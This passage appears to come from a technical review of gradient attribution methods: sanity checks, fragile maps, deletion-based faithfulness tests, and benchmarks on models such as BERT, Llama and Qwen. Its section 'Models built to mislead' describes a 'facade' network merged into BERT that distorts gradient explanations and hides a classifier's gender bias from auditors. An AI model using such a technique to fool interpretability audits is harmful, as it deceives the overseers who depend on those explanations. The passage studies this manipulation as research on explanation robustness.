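The matrices have a simple structure. Golden decomposes each one using singular value decomposition, which pairs input directions with output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. Across 100 short phrases, one pair accounted for nearly all of the first token's matrix in both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest output directions decode to "most" and "first". The input directions decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to tokens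 with no clear connection to the prompt. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), extends the analysis to a 70-billion-parameter model and reports output directions related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which the prompt never names.

Some resemblance between the output words and the prediction is almost inevitable. If one pair dominates a matrix, J_i x_i must point almost exactly along that pair's output direction, and these products add up to the vector that the model decodes as "most". The input directions are better evidence about which features of the embeddings matter, but they decode less consistently. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers decode to nothing intelligible, and the later ones mix "highway", "exit" and "coast" with "Saddam" and "Kuwait".

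Golden also tested whether the matrices have the effects their labels suggest. He computed a matrix for "The Golden Gate" from the middle of a model, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden gives one such example from each of three models and calls them pilot results. A matrix with one dominant pair maps nearly every input to the same direction, so the intervention may have worked much like adding a fixed vector for "Bridge".

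Golden says the map holds only for the exact prompt that produced it. The matrices are extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space. He considers this a minor limitation because real inputs are always tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens between them. But replacing "France" with "Italy" also requires a new set of matrices, so the old ones can't predict the effect of the swap. The detached Jacobian breaks down how the model computed one particular output, but doesn't estimate how nudging an embedding or replacing a token would change that output.

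## Whether gradient maps depend on what the network learned

An attribution map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some attribution methods. The researchers proposed two checks that destroy what a network has learned and test whether its maps change.

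### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

The first check destroys the trained weights, starting from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no trained weights remain.
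4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others as they were.

In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on unseen images. Anything its maps share with those of a network trained on the correct labels therefore can't come from the relationship between images and labels.

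They scrambled the weights of Inception v3, a photo classifier, and of smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They used only the smaller networks for the shuffled labels. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two maps by their averages, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all four.

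| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients | Signs changed at once, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still scored positively |

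One network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

### How the picture gets into the map

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black (value 0), so their Gradient × Input score is 0 whatever the network does. The digit then appears in the map because it is in the image. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels a score of 0.

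This also inflates the rank correlation of absolute values, because the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps. If the same 80% of pixels are zero in both maps and the values of the rest are unrelated, the correlation is still about 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*, made this objection to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo et al., *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They are two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome. When they left out the black pixels, randomizing the output layer was enough to lower the correlation to about 0.4. They attributed the remaining 0.4 to the digit's brightness, because multiplying the same image by two random vectors and ignoring the signs gives an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept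 the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues then reported results with and without the signs of the attributions, and their numbers agree with those of Sundararajan and Taly. Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, but a person looking at its map for a random network still sees a digit. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the way people view these maps needs more work.

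Even the plain gradient can show outlines when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is constant, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

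Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges naturally attract human attention, so a map full of edges tends to match what people expect. They cite two experiments that tested whether attribution maps help people predict a model's behaviour. The maps didn't help in one experiment and helped only weakly in the other.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomized the weights of a BERT model that classifies film reviews, layer by layer from the output down. The median cosine similarity between the new and original Integrated Gradients scores fell close to zero once the first of these layers was randomized, and it stayed there, whether or not they multiplied by the embedding. They attribute the difference from images to the final sum over each embedding's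 coordinates, in which positive and negative products cancel. Embeddings also lack the visible structure of a picture. The result suggests that Integrated Gradients scores for text depend on what the model learned, but the researchers averaged over only ten examples from one model that is now old.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a gradient back only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive, which produces much cleaner pictures. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that these pictures are clean because they are partial copies of the input.

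Their proof starts with a random network that has one layer of filters. Let y be a small patch of the image, let w_i be the filters, and let V_i be the weight with which filter i affects the logit at that patch. The two methods assign the patch

plain gradient: Σ V_i w_i

guided backpropagation: Σ max(V_i, 0) w_i

where both sums run over the active filters, those with w_i · y > 0. In the first sum, positive and negative V_i are equally common, so the terms cancel and leave only noise. In the second, no weight is negative, so the result is roughly proportional to the average active filter. A filter is active only if it points to the same side as y, and the average of many such filters points along y itself.

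Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters are active, two equal to (1, 1) and two equal to (1, −1). In each pair, one filter has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. The plain gradient is then zero, while guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. Doing this for every patch reproduces the image, almost regardless of which class is chosen.

The copy is good because each filter covers few pixels. For a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, around a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters did.

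Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so a trained network's guided map reproduces only part of the image. Even so, in VGG-16, a photo classifier, the guided map barely depended on the class. Over 10,000 images, switching classes changed it far less than it changed the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient considerably but left the guided map almost the same.

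Guided backpropagation therefore fails because it alters the gradient by discarding negative values, so its failure isn't evidence against the plain gradient. The repairs for transformers also alter the backward pass, but this argument doesn't apply to them because freezing, halving or flattening doesn't discard negative gradients.

### Disputes over the checks

The checks assume that a good map should change when the network does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do the same because nothing else is there. The two maps could then be similar even if the method is sound.

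To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture contains a digit and either a rectangle or a circle, and one network learns to identify the digit and another the shape. In another, each picture combines two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depends only on the first group of objects. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. They judged this by eye, and the network for paired photographs was only 77% accurate.

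Their result is compatible with the proof by Nie and colleagues. Training for a different task changes the filters, and the filters determine which parts of the image guided backpropagation reconstructs. A guided map can therefore show what a network's filters respond to while showing almost nothing about why the network scored one class higher than another.

A second objection concerns the use of similarity scores to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM contains the factor

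(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Uncorrelated noise has zero covariance, so it brings this factor close to zero. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with the model.

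Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact:

- If the lower layers ignore part of an image, no random layer above them can respond to it, so a correct map should leave that part blank both times.
- Skip connections carry signals around a scrambled layer. In ResNet-34, an image classifier that has them, the logits before and after the scrambling of a single layer were strongly correlated.
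- Strongly active units tend to stay influential. Suppose that one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and that random weights give the first group a positive total effect on a unit in the next layer. The weaker group's effect exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

A faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original map. Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and found that guided backpropagation identified influential regions better than the plain gradient did, although the plain gradient had done better in the randomisation checks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of them had helped to invent, also did badly in the checks and well with blurring. They agree that a map should respond to changes in the model, but would use the check only to establish whether it responds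 at all.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the ranking reliable with two revised tests. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that methods no longer score better because their maps are noisy. Gradient methods scored worse on this test, but the largest SSIM gap between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

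The second drops the comparison between maps and measures how complicated each one is. It sorts the scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over the bins, and reports

(ξ after randomising every layer − ξ before) / ξ before

A good method should get a positive score, because a random network has no clear reason for its output. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient, but the findings of Nie and colleagues suggest that this could be just because more of the picture gets through, which would raise the entropy. With guided backpropagation, a random VGG-16 reproduces every detail of a picture, while a trained one filters some of it out. The revised test also ranked random scores above SmoothGrad or GradCAM in some settings, though by small margins.

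None of the ten methods consistently ranked first. When Hedström and colleagues randomised the network, every method's maps changed at least somewhat, so all ten, including guided backpropagation, pass if the test requires only some change.

Passing that version proves very little. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its map would change completely after any scrambling. The plain gradient was also likely to pass, because a random network has different slopes from a trained one. The checks do rule out the suspicion that plain gradients merely detect edges, but they can't settle whether gradients show what a network has learned to use or only its local sensitivity, since scrambling the weights changes both.

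### Jagged functions and fragile maps

If a gradient shows what the network has learned, it should presumably be similar for inputs that the network treats alike. In deep ReLU networks it often isn't. A simple construction shows how depth can cause this. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, and a third copy gives four. With ten copies there are 512 peaks, and the slope switches between 1,024 and −1,024 about every thousandth of a unit. The gradient is correct at every point between the kinks, but a researcher who relied on it for a step of 0.01 might as well toss a coin.

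*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), by David Balduzzi and colleagues, found that in ordinary deep networks without skip connections, gradients increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper. Skip connections greatly reduce this effect. Transformers have them, so language models should be less affected.

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues presented attacks on attribution maps in 2017. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, explains how a slight change to an image can transform its map while the network's output stays constant. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks where the gradient can turn abruptly, and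 an attacker can exploit them.

The maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as b + ReLU(a − b), has such a kink. At a = 1.001 and b = 1, the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0). At a = 1 and b = 1.001, the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1). Both gradients are correct for tiny changes, but neither is a good guide to removing an input. Setting the larger number to zero lowers the output by only 0.001, while Gradient × Input predicts a fall of 1.001. In this case, the map is unstable because the slope holds over too short a distance to answer the replacement question, which is a problem even if nobody attacks the map.

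Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an image classifier with softplus, which smooths out their kinks, and the classifier's attributions then predicted the effects of changes to the input much better. The smoothed network is a slightly different function, so this improves the model's gradients rather than the attribution method.

Gradient maps can also be fragile without an attacker. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a network that forecasts regional weather. Adding noise to the input changed the prediction by only about 1%, but the areas with large gradients moved elsewhere on the weather map. SmoothGrad averages these misaligned maps, so its result is blurred. They suggest that in transformers, noise can change which positions attend to which, and that this changes the gradient because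 the attention weights are a factor in it. If so, the gradient correctly reflects a change in how the network reached nearly the same forecast, but it is still a poor guide for a meteorologist who wants to know which part of the atmosphere the forecast depended on.

### Models built to mislead

An attacker who controls the model can change its gradient maps without changing the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem about extending a function from part of a space, such as the thin region that contains realistic images, to the whole space. The extension can have any derivatives in directions perpendicular to that region.

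For example, suppose two inputs are always equal in real data. The models x₁ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) then agree on every real example, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (101, −100). These gradients differ only in an off-manifold direction, one that leads away from real data. When the inputs rise together, as they do in the data, both models have a slope of 1.

Text is an extreme case because the real inputs to a language model are sequences of tokens, which are isolated points in embedding space. A model's predictions on real text therefore don't mathematically constrain its gradients at those points. Any regularity in the gradients must come from the architecture and training.

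Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, attacked BERT in this way. They trained a small second network, the "facade", to give every class about the same output while having steep gradients on a chosen word, such as the first word of the input. They then added its outputs to the original model's and interleaved the two networks' weights so that the result looked like a single, larger BERT.

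The merged model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs in a logical inference test. The table shows how often the first word of a review got the highest score. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model to shrink its own gradients.

| Method | Original model | With facade | With facade and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
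| Gradient × Input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

The facade in Wang and colleagues' attack must resemble the rapid ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret described, with small values and steep slopes. Adding the same function to every logit would not have worked, because Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, and that shift would not change the loss's gradient.

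They attribute the resistance of Integrated Gradients to its giving identical functions identical attributions. But the plain gradient has this property too, so completeness is a more likely reason. If the facade's output barely changes between the baseline and the review, its contributions must add up to almost zero. Individual words could still get large scores of opposite sign, so completeness doesn't guarantee resistance, as the last column shows.

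The merged model's gradients accurately measure how fast the output changes under a small enough nudge to the first word, but they are a poor guide to what happens when that word is replaced. Wang and colleagues ran HotFlip, an attack that replaces words, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the prediction changes. For the original model, one replacement was enough in 31.7% of reviews. For the merged model, whose predictions were almost the same as the original's, HotFlip typically replaced the first word first, without changing the prediction, and 31.4% of reviews needed two replacements.

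This manipulation was a deliberate worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such gradients. It matters most when the company that built a model has something to hide from an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data skewed to make it rely on gender. In the original model, Gradient × Input scored words like "he" and "her" 15% above the average word. After they added a facade trained on film reviews, the same method scored those words 56% below average, while Integrated Gradients still scored them 54% above. An auditor could try to remove a facade by fine-tuning the model, but fine-tuning could also change what the model had learned. If the map then looked different, the auditor couldn't tell which change was responsible.

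## Tests that remove the highest-scoring inputs

The obvious way to check an attribution is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and run the model again. If those parts mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of parts at random. For gradients, this directly tests whether the effect of slightly changing part of the input can be used to estimate the effect of replacing it.

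### Deletion curves and their summaries

Suppose a classifier gives the review "great acting, superb script" a 0.95 probability of being positive. With only one adjective, the probability is 0.93, and with neither it is 0.50. The nouns have no effect. Ranking A is great, superb, acting, script, and ranking B is great, acting, superb, script. A deletion curve plots the probability as words are removed in ranked order.

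| Words removed | Ranking A | Ranking B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average drop | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The last row is a simple version of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where higher is better. Some papers instead report the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

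Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after the top-ranked words are removed. Removing the two top-ranked words gives 0.45 for ranking A and 0.02 for ranking B. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top-ranked words remain, so a smaller value is better. It is 0.02 when only "great" remains. An insertion curve tracks the output as words are restored to an empty input in order of rank.

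Even the random order gets 0.20, because every order ends with an empty review. These scores therefore mean little without a random baseline. They also depend on how many words are removed, since the two rankings look equally poor when only one word is removed.

### When the damage itself changes the output

Classifiers learn from whole photographs and language models from whole sentences. If the output changes when an input has holes in it, the missing parts may have mattered, or the model may simply handle holes badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 and proposed ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain:

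1. Compute an attribution map for every image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each image's pixels with a filler value.
3. Train a new classifier on the damaged images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

The new classifier was trained on inputs with parts removed, so a loss of accuracy should reflect a loss of information. A better attribution makes accuracy fall faster as more of the input is removed.

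Because of retraining, ROAR also tests whether an attribution is correct about the data rather than about the original model. If the film-review classifier from the first section uses only the five-star symbol, a correct attribution ranks the star first. But a classifier retrained without the star can use the word "excellent" instead and stay perfectly accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test.

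Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, also found that the area ROAR blanks out can itself reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out, but the new classifier can still read the answer from the position of the blank area. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good attribution gets a bad score.

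They describe this leak with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that the damaged image contains, and it limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the damaged image.

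In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the surviving pixels contain 0 bits of information about the class and the mask contains 1 bit. If the removed pixels are left obviously blank, the mask is fully visible and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filler hid the gap completely, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the classifier would have to guess. Rong and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and report that the masks leak significant class information there too.

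Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the gaps with noisy estimates designed to make the mask hard to detect. With this filler, they found that skipping the retraining barely changed the results, which cut one evaluation from 100 minutes to 43 seconds. It also made the rankings more consistent. Before the correction, a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came last of three methods when the highest-scoring pixels went first, and first when the lowest-scoring pixels went first. Afterwards it came first in both orders. (A variant of ROAR called DiffROAR compares the highest-scoring pixels directly with the lowest-scoring ones.)

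Removed words are harder to fill in neutrally than removed pixels. Neighbouring pixels give a fair estimate of a missing one, but a word that fits naturally in "The capital of ___ is" would be another country, which replaces the information instead of removing it. The language-model tests below use zero vectors, padding or masks and do not retrain the model, so Hooker's objection still applies to them.

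### Local sensitivity as a score for language models

*Jacobian Scopes* makes an explicit case for local sensitivity. Let y be the final hidden vector, after the last normalisation, from which a model computes its next-token logits. For each input token t, the Jacobian J_t = ∂y/∂x_t contains the derivative of every coordinate of y with respect to every coordinate of the token's embedding. The token's score is

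influence_t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖

where v is a direction that the researcher chooses. To first order, a nudge of length ε to the embedding can move y along v by at most ε times this score. The paper uses three directions:

- *Semantic Scope* uses the output vector of the target token, so the score is the length of the target logit's gradient, or raw saliency.
- *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole probability distribution most.
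- *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of y itself, so the score measures sensitivity of the length of y, which scales all the logits together.

The test covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. It used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word requires wide context to predict, and IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations. The researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the falls in the correct token's log-probability into an AOPC score. The table shows scores for four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, without the minus signs, so higher is better.

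| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

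Every gradient method clearly beat random removal. Integrated Gradients gained little from using 20 gradients per passage, and was significantly better than the best of the three Scopes only in the combination in the last column.

The paper computes "Gradient × Input" by multiplying each coordinate by its derivative and taking the length of the resulting vector, whereas the usual score is the sum of those products. Positive and negative products can't cancel in a length, so this version avoids the near-zero totals that normalisation can cause. Its good results therefore don't carry over to the usual score.

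The best Scope significantly beat the best other method in ten of the twelve combinations. Its average advantage was never more than 0.16, small compared with most gaps between gradients and random removal. The researchers chose the best method on each side from the same results they then tested, which tends to exaggerate differences between close competitors.

### Why scores that ignore the target did so well

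The fall in AOPC is specific to the correct token. Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use that token, yet they usually matched or beat the methods that do. According to the paper, this is because the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

The formula for Fisher Scope makes this more precise. Its direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

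F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) W

where p contains the token probabilities and the rows of W are the tokens' output vectors w. If only "Paris" and "Rome" have any appreciable probability, this simplifies to

F = p_Paris · p_Rome · (w_Paris − w_Rome)(w_Paris − w_Rome)ᵀ

This matrix has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, w_Paris − w_Rome, so Fisher Scope ranks the input tokens by the length of the gradient of "Paris" minus "Rome". With more candidates, F is the sum of such terms over all pairs. Fisher Scope therefore resembles a contrastive gradient in which the model's probabilities determine the contrast. If the correct token is among the likely ones, the score includes it without anyone specifying it.

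Adding the same vector to every row of W leaves F unchanged, because that vector cancels in each difference. Fisher Scope is therefore unaffected by the softmax shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described, which can change the gradient of a single logit without changing any prediction. The three methods that use the target all differentiate its raw logit, although the test measures its log-probability. The comparison shows that a raw logit is a poor choice of output. It doesn't show that knowing the target is useless, because it doesn't include the gradient of the log-probability or of a chosen difference between two logits.

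Keeping only the leading direction discards most of the total sensitivity in F, since that direction accounts for about 37% of it on average in Llama-3.2 1B. However, using up to 256 directions improved the removal scores only slightly and required up to 256 times as many backward passes.

Temperature Scope had the best result on LAMBADA for both Qwen models, which is harder to explain because its score depends on the learned rescaling in the last normalisation. Before that rescaling changes the coordinates by different amounts, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its divisor. Without the rescaling, the length of y would hardly vary and Temperature Scope would be close to zero for every token.

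### How much depends on the filler

*Jacobian Scopes* repeats the whole test with padding tokens in place of zero vectors. For the Llama and Qwen models, gradient methods still did several times as well as random removal. With Gemma-3 1B on translation, Fisher Scope fell from 1.39 to 1.03 while random removal rose from 0.41 to 0.85, so the ratio between them shrank from 3.4 to 1.2. With Gemma-3 4B on the story passages, the ratio fell from about 6 to about 2.

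Random removal picks tokens regardless of their meaning, so the doubling of its score on Gemma-3 1B must come from the filler. One of the paper's Scopes had the best or joint-best average in all twelve combinations with padding, as the paper emphasises, but on Gemma-3 1B the five gradient methods differed by no more than 0.02.

### A test in which plain gradients failed

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They measured "disruption", the probability of the correct token after zeroing the top-scoring tokens, and "recovery", the probability when only those tokens remain. Their total is recovery minus disruption, summarised over different numbers of tokens.

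| Method | Facts (Known 1000) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × Input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient did slightly better than random on facts and slightly worse than random on the other two tasks. Integrated Gradients, which *Jacobian Scopes* considers poorly suited to language models, did much better. The last row shows the method Jantsch and colleagues propose, which sends the target's output vector backwards through a partly frozen network, much like the repaired gradients for transformers.

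The results may conflict partly because the tests removed tokens from different parts of the input. For SQuAD and IMDb, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or review, leaving the question and instructions intact. *Jacobian Scopes* could remove tokens from the general context, including words close to the prediction. A score that mainly distinguishes nearby tokens from distant ones would do well on that test but poorly within a passage or review. The models and tasks also differ, and the papers may use different methods to reduce a gradient vector to one number.

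It is hard for any method to do well on the film reviews. When random tokens were removed, Llama still gave the right answer an average probability of about 84%, because long reviews express the same opinion in many ways. Removing the tokens that the best method scored highest lowered this only to 69%.

### Masking tokens to undo real errors

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attributions on 60 mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led towards a correct answer. They then ranked the input tokens with each attribution method and masked them, starting with the highest-scoring, until the wrong token was no longer the model's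 top prediction.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors removed | Share of the score on the top ten content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

The plain gradient succeeded in 58 of the 60 cases but needed about twice as many tokens. Its scores were also spread more evenly across tokens, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for AttnLRP. The coefficient is 0 when all tokens score equally and approaches 1 when a single token has the whole score.

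Tan and colleagues call these errors fixed, but their test required only that the model stop preferring the wrong token, and the model could have preferred another wrong one instead. They also don't report how many randomly chosen tokens must be masked to get the same result. That comparison matters most for short prompts, such as the instruction-following ones, which average 54 tokens. The software-tool prompts average more than 12,000 tokens, so masking a few at random would probably miss anything important.

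Tan and colleagues also selected which failures to study. They kept only 17% to 41% of the original failures, depending on the benchmark, mainly because they required each one to have an alternative token that led to the correct answer. The results may not extend to errors that develop gradually over a long calculation.

One example shows how easily human expectations affect the comparison. A user asks for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan that contains no commas, and the model writes a comma. The plain gradient gives its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP emphasises "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient is less faithful. But elsewhere they use the same prompt as an example of a model giving too little weight to "commas". If the model largely ignored the instruction, a faithful attribution needn't rank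 the instruction highly.

### Better scores from keeping more words

Removing whole tokens in order of rank ignores how far apart their scores are. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses the scores themselves. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. The test measures sufficiency by how close the model's output probabilities stay to the original ones. For comprehensiveness, it reverses the probabilities of keeping each embedding, so those of high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be set to zero.

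Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on soft sufficiency by giving every token a high score. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 0.84 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.4, which gives the second an advantage unrelated to how well it identifies the important tokens.

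The effect was large for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

| Method | Words kept on average | Uncorrected sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Raw saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second of eight methods. The winner, Grad-ELLM, is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

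Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average to a target π. In the three-token example, α = ½ turns the first set of scores into the second, and both methods then keep the same number of tokens. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. With the correction, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

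The corrected results for the largest model, averaged over five datasets, are less favourable to gradients on comprehensiveness. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-70B | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.377 |
| Raw saliency | 0.60 | 0.385 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.59 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.366 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.62 | 0.416 |
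| Grad-ELLM | 0.59 | 0.420 |

All the gradient methods found tokens that helped preserve the output, but removing their high-scoring tokens disrupted the output about as much as removing random tokens. Grad-ELLM's narrow lead on comprehensiveness is hard to interpret because Huang and Chan used these same measures to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model.

The correction equalises the average number of tokens kept, but not the spread of the scores. Two methods that rank tokens identically can still differ after it, because raising one method's scores to a power doesn't generally reproduce the other's. Huang and Chan consider this desirable because they want to test the scores as well as the ranking.

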